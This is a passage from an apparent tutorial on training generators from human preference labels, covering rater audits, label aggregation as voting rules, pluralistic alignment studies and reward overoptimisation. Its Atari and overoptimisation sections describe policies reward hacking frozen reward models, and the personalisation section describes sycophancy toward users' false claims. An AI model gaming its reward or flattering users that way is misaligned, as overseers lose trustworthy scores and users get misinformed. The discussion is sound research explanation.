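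Suppose 200 players have each compared 15 pairs, giving 3,000 labels. A week later, the team runs four checks. In each of the first three, 150 players judge one of their earlier pairs again. In the fourth, players compare 200 levels with copies that have an empty stretch added. The four checks add 650 comparisons, which take about 43 hours and would cost around $700 at $16 an hour. The team also tests the reward model on 200 choices between levels of equal length, using labels it held back from training. The results below are invented to show how to read such an audit.

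| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same pair, same order, same question | Same answer 120 times out of 150 (80%) |
| Same pair, order swapped | Same answer 105 times out of 150 (70%) |
| Same pair, "more fun" changed to "enjoyed more" | Same answer 117 times out of 150 (78%) |
| Original level against a padded copy | Players chose the padded copy 104 times out of 200 (52%) |
| Reward model on pairs of equal length | Correct 116 times out of 200 (58%), compared with 72% on all pairs |

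Some answers change because players were unsure or because a level is less surprising the second time. This affects all three checks, so the first result is the baseline for the other two. Rewording the question lowered agreement by only two points, which could easily be chance. Players who always take "fun" to mean "difficult" would pass all of these checks, so the team should also ask some players to explain their choices.

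Swapping the order lowered agreement by ten points. With 150 answers in each check, chance could occasionally produce a gap this large, so the team also looks at the original labels. Players chose the second level in 1,650 of the 3,000 comparisons, or 55%, far more than chance would produce. Both results would be expected if players automatically pick the second level in one comparison out of ten. In those comparisons, they would choose the same level again in a plain repeat but the other level when the order is swapped.

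As long as the order is random, these automatic choices favor no level. They act like random answers, so the correction Christiano and colleagues used for a 10% rate of random answers would handle them. But if the team tested a new generator by always showing its levels second, the new levels would win 55% of the time even if they were no better.

Players were almost evenly split between the original levels and the padded copies, so there is no sign that they reward length for its own sake. But the reward model's accuracy fell from 72% to 58% on pairs of equal length. This may be partly because those levels are harder for players to tell apart, which the team can check by repeating some of the pairs. If players' answers are as stable on these pairs as on others, the model is relying too much on length. The team should then collect more labels on pairs of equal length and add the padded pairs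 to the training data as ties. Labelling every padded copy as the loser, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would train the model to score long levels lower, even though these players don't dislike them.

Before removing anyone for inconsistency, the team should check which players would be removed. Suppose half of the 150 players in the first check were beginners, and 54 of the 75 beginners repeated their answer, compared with 66 of the 75 experienced players. Dropping everyone who changed their answer would remove 28% of the beginners and 12% of the experienced players. A larger share of the generator's training labels would then come from people who find its levels easy. Collecting extra labels from beginners instead would keep them in the data and make their average more reliable.

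## Combining labels when raters disagree

Even after the studio team corrects the biases it can find, players will still disagree because they enjoy different things. The reward model gives each output a single number, so training has to settle those disagreements. For example, suppose the studio wants a shopkeeper in its game to tell jokes, and players have compared three jokes.

### One reward for many people is a voting rule

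Joke A is a pun, joke B is a dry remark, and joke C is a clumsy rewording of B. Pun lovers, who make up 60% of the players, rank A over B over C. Pun haters, the other 40%, rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each joke wins.

| Joke | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the pun | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, the dry remark | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
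| C, the rewording | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pun would win a series of head-to-head votes, since it beats each of the other jokes 60 to 40. But if the team shows every pair equally often, pools the labels and fits the Bradley–Terry model, B gets the highest score, 1.55, while the pun gets 1.24 and C gets 0. These scores predict that players will choose B over the pun 58% of the time, but 60% of them chose the pun. No set of scores can match all three results, and winning every comparison with C raises B's score. If the shopkeeper starts by telling the jokes equally often, training with β = 0.25 makes it tell B 77% of the time and the pun 23%.

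Suppose the team drops C. The pun beats B 60 to 40, and the same training makes the shopkeeper tell the pun 84% of the time, though nobody has changed their mind about either joke. If the team had added a clumsy rewording of the pun instead of one of B, the pun would have averaged a win rate of 80% and B only 40%. The team can therefore determine which joke wins by choosing which one to reword badly.

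This can easily happen by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that applies voting theory to AI training, describes a correction that gives each output less weight the more similar outputs there are. Using this correction still requires someone to define what counts as similar.

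The ranking also depends on how often each joke appears. If software draws the jokes for each comparison at random, the pun ranks first when fewer than one draw in five is C. The pun also ranks first if the team replaces the labels for each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this to remove noise. Doing so amounts to switching to the Copeland rule, a voting rule that ranks outputs by how many majority votes they win.

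### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the example is a case of a general rule. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. In the example, the hidden context is whether the player likes puns.

When there is hidden context, each output has its own score, and the data contain unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank the outputs by their average win rates. This is because each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins at the best fit, and predicted wins rise with an output's score. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the Borda count.

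The Borda count tends to rank outputs that most people find acceptable above those that divide people. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this favors the bland over the distinctive, which is a serious drawback for humor. Because a neural network has to use the same weights for every output, it can also produce results that no sensible voting rule would allow. The survey describes a proof that such a model can score one output above another that every rater prefers.

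The rule does no harm if hidden context acts like the same random noise on every output, because the learned order then matches the order of people's average enjoyment. It fails when a minority cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' labels. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users save a few seconds of reading, but a few may miss out on money for college. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover people's average utility from such comparisons, however many it has.

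Voting rules also give people reasons to lie. If more than a third of the pun lovers pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below 60% and the pun comes first. Players judging a shopkeeper's jokes are unlikely to lie, but people labelling a chatbot's political answers might.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of one number. In one version, each output has a mean score μ and a spread σ:

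P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability, using the normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's spread is 2, it wins only 69%. The model can therefore account for some inconsistent results by giving a wide spread to the joke that divides people.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of response comparisons. Half of the labels record which response was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless, but the reward model isn't given the question the rater answered. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and only 0.53 for the two combined. A low figure like this is a sign that something the team hasn't recorded is affecting the labels.

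Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. A second version of their model, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so 32% of the time when judged by its average prediction. The rate fell to 13% when they instead used a score from the bottom 1% of the predicted range, and the model recognised helpful responses about as well as before. They did not train chatbots on these reward models.

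Pessimism makes sense when the worst case is a dangerous answer. For the shopkeeper, it would rule out any joke that some players hate, including the pun. The team would do better to use the spread in ratings to find jokes that divide players, and then ask those players why they disagree.

### How much enjoyment a single reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how badly training on comparisons can serve people on average. They assume that each user values every output at some number between 0 and 1, called its utility. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between two scores replaced by s times the gap between that user's utilities. The number s is how reliably choices follow utilities. With s = 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99% of the time. The researchers then define:

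distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A method's distortion is the worst value of this ratio over all possible populations of users, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the enjoyment they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of players value one joke at 1 and every other joke at 0, while the remaining 80% value that joke at 0 and every other joke at 0.1. The joke's average utility is 0.20, and each of the others has 0.08. With s = 5, the 20% choose it over another joke 99% of the time and the 80% choose it 38% of the time, which comes to 50% overall. The other jokes also split evenly against one another, so no method can tell from the comparisons which joke has two and a half times the average utility of the others.

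If each user makes one comparison, Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5. The table compares the guarantees when s is large. Its last column covers training that must keep the policy close to the starting model, as chatbot training usually does.

| Method | Policy can change freely | Policy has to stay close to the starting model |
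|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about s / 2 | At least about s / 2 |
| Nash learning | About s / 2 | About s / 2 |
| RLHF or DPO | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Can grow exponentially with s |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose outputs people would choose at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy, without giving outputs scores. When preferences form a cycle, the policy is a mixture of outputs. In the shopkeeper example, the policy would always tell the pun, because the pun beats both other jokes. This method has the best possible guarantee for average utility, but the pun haters would hear their least favorite joke every time.

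The exponential loss for RLHF depends on an unusual situation. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve an excellent level C, which the starting generator hardly ever makes, so in practice training can only choose between levels A and B. Almost everyone mildly enjoys A, and a tiny group loves B. Both lose to C nearly every time, so their scores depend mainly on their rare wins. With s = 10, one B fan in 5,000 players can be enough for B to beat C more often than A does. A policy trained hard on these scores will then make B, although average enjoyment of A is about 500 times as high.

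Haghtalab also worked on a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. It analyzes RLHF with limits on how large a reward can be, and shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the outputs people compare and those the starting model produces. In a typical case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to s × B, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of how many times more or less common an output is in the comparisons than in the starting model. Without a mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users differ.

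This complicates the earlier advice to show raters deliberately varied candidates, since doing so creates a mismatch between the comparisons and the generator's output. But the logarithm grows slowly, so a level that is ten times as common in the comparisons as in the generator's output adds only 2.3, and one that is a hundred times as common adds 4.6. The studio team can include some unusual levels with little risk, as long as it doesn't compare everything with a few favorites that the generator can't make.

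All these results take average utility as the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends averaging with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives it from widely accepted axioms. The paper acknowledges that the theorem is about gambles, while the paper's own utilities are for definite outcomes. RLHF may also fail to maximize average utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, after RLHF, giving some sources of labels more weight could still raise average welfare, while giving others more weight could lower it. RLHF guarantees only that these effects cancel out across all sources.

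### An experiment with different groups' labels

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of raters and the handling of disagreement change real models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the research platform Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness on a five-point agreement scale. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

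All the requests were about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, and some followed an instruction such as answering as "someone who believes in patriarchy". Raters could therefore expect offensive answers. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed 85% of the time, counting even a 4 and a 5 as different. Raters also found 21% of the responses they considered emotionally aware to be toxic, an overlap that a single score would hide.

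A statistical model that took account of age, gender, politics, ethnicity and country found these differences:

- Men rated responses 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated them 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
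- People aged 51 to 60 rated them 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

The model was built for ordered ratings, so the percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal, so knowing someone's group helps only a little in predicting how they will rate a response. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

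Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train language models on one group's labels at a time, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They repeated each experiment with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' labels scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' labels. The difference between models trained on White and Black participants' labels was nearly as large. Models trained on women's labels scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

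These effects run in the direction one would expect, since a model learns less restraint from raters who object to less. They don't show that liberal or White raters produce better models, because the scores for emotional awareness came from GPT-4o mini, whose standard may be closer to theirs. Those scores agreed with human experts' judgments 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether people in each group would have preferred the model trained on their own group's labels.

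In the other experiments, the technical choices mattered more than the choice of group. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings, combined in five ways:

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

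Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did almost as well with only one label per response, so having more training examples may explain only part of the advantage. Training seems to work better when one person's strong objection still affects the label. If two people rate a response 2 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority label is 2 but the average is 3. Requiring full agreement did worst, probably because it discarded most of the data.

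The length of the scale had a smaller effect. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and two-point ratings by 0.198. The researchers made the two-point version by dropping all neutral ratings, so it also had less data.

Finally, they compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to each request and favors those that score above the group's average. When trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. This is one set-up with small models, so it is weak evidence against the more common view that reinforcement learning does better. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when trained on toxicity alone.

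The study doesn't show how to combine raters' labels of what is fun. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be less toxic, so any reduction could count as progress, but pun lovers and pun haters disagree about whether the shopkeeper should make more puns or fewer. Keeping every label doesn't give each group what it wants either, because each model still learned one way of responding from all the labels.

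### What each rule does to two audiences

To compare rules for the shopkeeper, the team needs to know how much players enjoy each joke, as well as how they rank the jokes. Suppose that, out of 10, pun lovers give the pun 9, the dry remark 4 and its rewording 3, while pun haters give them 1, 6 and 5. These numbers fit the rankings used so far. The table assumes that both audiences use the scale in the same way and that the shopkeeper starts out telling the jokes equally often. Under a rule that chooses a single joke, the shopkeeper always tells that joke.

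| Rule | What the shopkeeper tells | Pun lovers' enjoyment | Pun haters' enjoyment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | The pun | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Highest average win rate | The dry remark | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Highest average enjoyment | The pun | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Best result for the worse-off audience | The pun 20% of the time, the dry remark 80% | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Majority of a jury made up mostly of pun haters | The dry remark | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
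| Each audience's favorite in proportion to its size | The pun 60%, the dry remark 40% | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Any joke that most players find acceptable | The pun 50%, the dry remark 50% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| A separate reward for each audience | Each audience's favorite | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |

The pun wins here under both majority voting and average enjoyment, but for different reasons. If pun lovers rated the dry remark 7 instead of 4, its average would rise to 6.6 and it would beat the pun. Nobody's ranking would have changed, so the pun would still win a majority vote. The team can tell these situations apart only with ratings or prices, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected.

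**Protecting the worse-off audience** keeps the policy from serving only the majority. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, trains for the group that the policy serves worst, regardless of that group's size. If pun haters were only 1% of players, the shopkeeper would still tell the pun just 20% of the time, and the other 99% would get 5 instead of 9. Someone also has to decide which groups count, since almost any policy serves some group badly.

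This rule also needs more than one comparison from each rater. When each person makes only one, an even split between two jokes could mean that no one has a strong preference, or that half the players love one and hate the other. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under certain assumptions. The studio team already collects about 15 from each player, so it only has to record who gave which label.

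With **a chosen jury**, the developer decides explicitly whose taste counts. In jury learning, a model predicts how each rater would judge an output, and the developer chooses which raters' predicted votes to count. If 90% of the studio's labels came from pun lovers because they answer more surveys, the studio could choose a jury that restores the true 60–40 split. It could also give pun haters most of the seats, and then the dry remark would win. The method doesn't show which jury is fair, but other people can at least see the choice and object to it.

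**Matching each audience's share** means both audiences often hear the other's favorite, even though the method sounds fair. A good overall match can also hide large errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, gives an example with two equally large groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose a certain answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall figure of 50%. The team should therefore check results for each audience separately.

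### Several acceptable answers

Players comparing two jokes have to pick a winner even when they would be happy with either. The table's acceptance rule instead uses the share of players who find each joke acceptable. If a score of 4 or more counts as acceptable, all players accept the dry remark, 60% accept the pun and 40% accept the rewording. The team could give the same reward to every joke that most players accept and a much lower one to the rest, so that training removes the rewording and leaves the other two equally common.

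In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge chatbot answers to 107 requests on topics where religion, language or region might affect the answer. For each request, three people marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and explained why. The paper gives the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. It can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Rewarding only the most popular answer would teach a model to ignore the other.

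Choosing one winner per request made small differences in support look large. For 85 of the 107 requests (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three raters. When only one response per request could win, response A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times. But A had majority support for 79 requests, B for 80 and C for 73.

Raters accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of requests would still have had two or more responses with majority support, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that most responses were good enough for most people, but not that they expressed different cultural points of view. The raters' written reasons are better evidence of that, and Chua and colleagues use some of them to argue that the losing responses reflected coherent local or practical concerns. They didn't train a reward model, so the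 effect on a chatbot is unknown.

Asking about acceptability is an easy way for the studio team to keep some variety. But a joke that everyone finds barely acceptable then gets as much reward as one that most players love. The team could use acceptability to decide which jokes to keep and comparisons to decide how often to tell each one.

### Separate and personal rewards

Giving each audience its favorite joke produces the highest average in the table, higher than any single joke could. This requires the software to identify the audience. Games can often do so from records of how each person plays, and chatbots with user accounts can use settings and past conversations.

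This is harder when groups overlap. A player can be a beginner, a puzzle fan and a pun hater at once, but hears only one joke at a time. Ten such groups can combine in 1,024 ways, far too many to train a separate reward model for each. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that trains one policy for all the groups, using one comparison per user. It searches for a policy such that, within every group, no fixed mixture of outputs would be much more popular on average than the policy's own. The data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but very small groups require a lot.

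The researchers tested the method on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everybody. This means the best single mixture of coffees for that group would have been, on average, 8% better than what that group got with the method, and 28% better than what it got with Nash learning.

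Brodkey and colleagues also proved that groups do not help in the worst case if membership reveals nothing about taste, and that the loss nearly disappears when members share a favorite. Demographic groups may not help much by this standard, because people within them disagreed so much in the study by Ali and colleagues. The studio would probably do better to group players by how they play, which helped Pedersen and colleagues predict fun.

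The team could go further and train a separate reward for each player. Few players would provide enough labels, so training would also have to use labels from people with similar tastes. Two other objections would remain even with more data.

The first is flattery. When many people's labels train one reward, the labels of those who dislike flattery reduce it for everyone. Suppose one user prefers a chatbot that agrees with their false claims 90% of the time, and another user does so 34% of the time. Their pooled labels favor agreement 62% of the time, as in the earlier example of sycophancy, where training with β = 1 raised the rate of agreement from 20% to 29%. With personal rewards and the same β, the chatbot would agree with the first user's false claims 69% of the time and with the second user's 11% of the time, so the user who most needs correction would get the least.

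The second is fragmentation. Players who each have their own shopkeeper no longer have the same jokes to repeat to one another, and if everyone has different levels, they can't compare scores. This is a small loss in a game. It would be more serious if people asking a chatbot about an election each received the account they liked best, because they would have fewer facts in common to argue from. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate aim from representing disagreement, since a system can predict one user's preferences well without reflecting the range of views in a population.

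Both objections are weaker for matters of taste than for matters of fact. A developer can use each person's labels to set how dry the humor is or how long the answers are, and keep a shared reward for truth and safety. A player who hates puns isn't wrong, so the studio has little reason to keep giving that player puns.

When everyone has to get the same output, the team can still show that raters disagreed. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and less than a quarter of that disagreement was due to mistakes. They recommend releasing each rater's labels rather than only the combined result. One of the two datasets, HelpSteer2, originally gave only average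 scores and later added the individual ones. Anyone who objects to how its developers combined the labels can use the individual scores to try another rule and see which outputs win.

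## Training on the learned reward and checking the result with people

Once the team has decided how to combine its labels, it can train the generator to raise the reward model's score. The score will almost certainly go up, because the learning algorithm adjusts the generator until it does. Players may not enjoy the levels more, though, and the team can only find out by asking them.

### Overoptimisation

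A reward model is most reliable for levels like the ones players labelled. Training moves the generator away from those levels, and the reward model mistakenly gives some of the new ones high scores, as it did with the conversations whose humor score rose when someone added "Haha!". The learning algorithm makes every high-scoring level more common, including the ones with mistaken scores. Early in training, the average score rises mostly because the levels get better. Later, more and more of the rise comes from scoring mistakes, until players like the levels less even though the score keeps rising, which is called overoptimisation.

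Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. Finally, they used the large model to score the policies' responses, and called the result the gold score.

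As training went on, the gold score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve for reinforcement learning as

gain = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and starting policies, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain is greatest when log d = a/b − 1. Relative to that point, the curve has the same shape for any a and b:

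| KL divergence, compared with the best stopping point | Share of the greatest gain |
|---|---|
| A quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| About 7.4 times | None |

Beyond the last row, the trained policy is worse than the one it started from. The studio team can't calculate its best stopping point in advance because it doesn't know a and b. But it could save a copy of the generator each time the KL divergence doubles and have players compare levels from the copies. If the formula holds, a copy near the peak will have about 98% of the maximum gain. The formula is only a rough guide for game levels because it comes from work on language models that used another model as the judge.

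The usual penalty for changing the policy, with its strength set by β, didn't solve the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty got higher scores from the smaller reward model than policies trained without it, but their gold scores weren't measurably higher. For the studio team, a larger β may therefore do little more than stopping early would.

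Later work found that DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model. The 2024 study of such methods used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, and the same curve fitted them well. Correcting for length didn't help and may have made the problem worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best point to stop training must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from, and studies how far to train for a given number.

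Ackermann and Ishida (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduced the problem without collecting new labels. As the policy changes, their method retrains the reward model and gives more weight to labelled outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The resulting policies were better at summarising and chatting. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other remedies, such as accounting for the reward model's uncertainty or merging several reward models. None of these methods can show whether players would like a kind of level that no player has seen.

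### When labelling stops too early

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same shots. The reward model had learned only part of what makes good play. A program had supplied the labels from the game's real score, so careless raters can't have caused the failure.

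In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained policies to play nine games. The policies first imitated an expert player, then trained with a reward model learned from comparisons of short clips. A program labelled most of the comparisons. After a successful run, the researchers froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new policy did much worse than the original. Its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed, which researchers call reward hacking.

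In the original runs, people kept labelling clips during training. When a policy found a loophole, they saw the behavior in the clips and gave it bad labels. Scores sometimes dropped for a while, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They collected just 500 of their 6,800 labels before training on the learned reward began. If the studio team uses all 3,000 of its labels at the start, it will have none for the levels that the trained generator makes.

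Ibarz and colleagues also deliberately added mistakes to the program's labels. Human contractors had made mistakes in 5–10% of comparisons. Mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but serious damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Some labels caused problems even though they reflected what the contractors wanted. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the score, and the policy became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth missing the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Each game and setting had only one run with human labels, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The studio team could have the same problem if players mark down every level in which they die, since the generator might learn to make levels without any danger.

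### Training for humor

Researchers could compare the Atari results with a real game score, but they need someone to judge humor. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang and colleagues used their caption ratings to train Mistral 7B, a small language model. They first had it imitate human captions and then trained it with either RLHF or DPO. They also tried best-of-N sampling, in which the original model writes several captions and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons, and versions of GPT-4 compared these with ten human captions from the middle of the ranking.

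| Version | All ten captions judged funnier | Best caption judged funnier | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 12.6% | 0.53 |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.49 |
| Imitation only | 14.3% | 8.2% | 0.58 |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 24.7% | 13.2% | 0.60 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% | 0.71 |

RLHF raised the captions' scores from the reward model but only brought the captions back to about the original model's level. Part of the reason is that imitation had made the model worse, probably because most of the captions it imitated weren't very funny. The same reward model was still useful for choosing among the original model's captions. Zhang and colleagues suggest it could rank ordinary captions but not the unusual ones the policy began to write during training. Changing a single word can ruin a joke, so a caption can look much like the labelled ones and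 still not be funny.

These results are for a small model from 2023, and the judges were also models. GPT-4 Turbo preferred captions by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to the ten best human captions 54.4% of the time. Paid workers preferred the AI captions much less often, and a former *New Yorker* cartoon editor, who found them too wordy, almost never did. A team that relied on GPT-4 Turbo would have concluded that AI wrote better captions than the contest's best entrants.

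In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) tested whether further training improves a model that has already learned to imitate better jokes. Two large models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 headlines and word pairs, in the voices of six comic characters, including a cynic and an absurdist. An AI judge ranked the jokes, and a seven-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the ten best for each prompt. The researchers then trained one copy of this model with DPO and another with a variant of GRPO that gives higher-ranked jokes more weight.

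On a test with 400 prompts, the imitation model had a rating of 1,128, the DPO copy 1,124 and the GRPO copy 1,071. At these ratings, the imitation model would beat the DPO copy in just under 51% of comparisons and the GRPO copy in 58%. The AI judge used for these ratings had also ranked the training jokes. A second AI judge put DPO slightly ahead of imitation. The GRPO variant trained only on jokes already written, without scoring new ones, so this was not a test of ordinary reinforcement learning.

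Ajayi and Mitra also ran a blind test with people, but it was too small to settle the question. Three volunteers compared 60 pairs of jokes without knowing which models had written them. The pairs covered 12 different match-ups, so only five pairs compared imitation with DPO and only five compared imitation with GRPO. If two models are equally funny, there is still a 38% chance that one of them will win at least four of the five pairs.

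The three volunteers all chose the same joke in 19 of the 60 pairs (31.7%). Three people choosing at random would all agree on about 15 pairs, and would agree on 19 or more about 15% of the time. Ajayi and Mitra report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 with the AI judge counted as a fourth rater, but this is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since the three volunteers' choices alone give an alpha of about 0.1. The AI judge matched the majority in 58.3% of pairs, which Ajayi and Mitra describe as well above chance, although coin flips would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

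### Offensive jokes

Even an accurate humor score can reward jokes that a studio wouldn't want. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models by having them complete 10,000 jokes whose openings contained no stereotypes. The results were scored by a model trained on Reddit upvotes and by a general language model. The Reddit model scored jokes with stereotypes up to 10% higher and jokes with toxic content up to 20% higher, depending on which model had written them. The general model rated 81% of strongly stereotyped jokes hilarious, compared with 69% of jokes without stereotypes.

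Dogra and colleagues checked against human taste using existing judgments of satirical headlines. Among GPT-4's headlines, 21% of those that people found funny contained stereotypes, compared with 9% of those they didn't. That is about eight headlines out of 39 and five out of 55, so the difference is uncertain, but headlines by two other models showed the same tendency. The toxicity results were mixed, and they are hard to interpret because the AI judge also flagged more than 80% of the original, serious headlines as toxic.

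Dogra and colleagues didn't train a policy on these scores. If the studio team trained its shopkeeper only to be funny, the shopkeeper could well learn to insult people. Telling it to avoid being offensive might not be enough, since such an instruction reduced stereotyped jokes only from 61% to 52% in one model and from 61% to 44% in another. The team should collect separate labels for offensiveness, including some from the people the jokes are about, and give offensive jokes a low reward however funny they are.

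### Training for fiction

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a subjective quality comes from the story-writing model of Li and colleagues. For each prompt, the policy wrote several story continuations. The AI judge trained on screenwriters' choices compared one of these, picked at random, with each of the others, which earned +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. People then compared the trained model's stories with those of other models for 300 new prompts.

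| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The model in the first row had learned only by imitating published novels, so reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation here. The quality of the reward also mattered. The Bradley–Terry model agreed with screenwriters on only 54% of test pairs, while the AI judge agreed on 68%. When Li and colleagues changed only the reward, people preferred the model trained on the AI judge's verdicts in 62.7% of comparisons.

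Continuing a story may suit reinforcement learning better than writing captions does. Each prompt contained an outline, character profiles and the story so far, so the judge's work was partly to check whether the continuation fitted them. One badly chosen word also does less damage to a long passage than to a one-line joke. People also rated coherence, creativity and engagement, but a story can seem creative on its own even if it resembles the other 299 stories.

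### Loss of variety

Suppose the generator learns that players enjoy a long jump followed by a row of turtles. The first two levels with this pattern are fun, but by the tenth the player is bored. Each level might still win a comparison with a level from the old generator, so ordinary pairwise labels don't record the boredom.

When a policy chooses among a few known outputs, the team can calculate their effective number:

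effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared probabilities)

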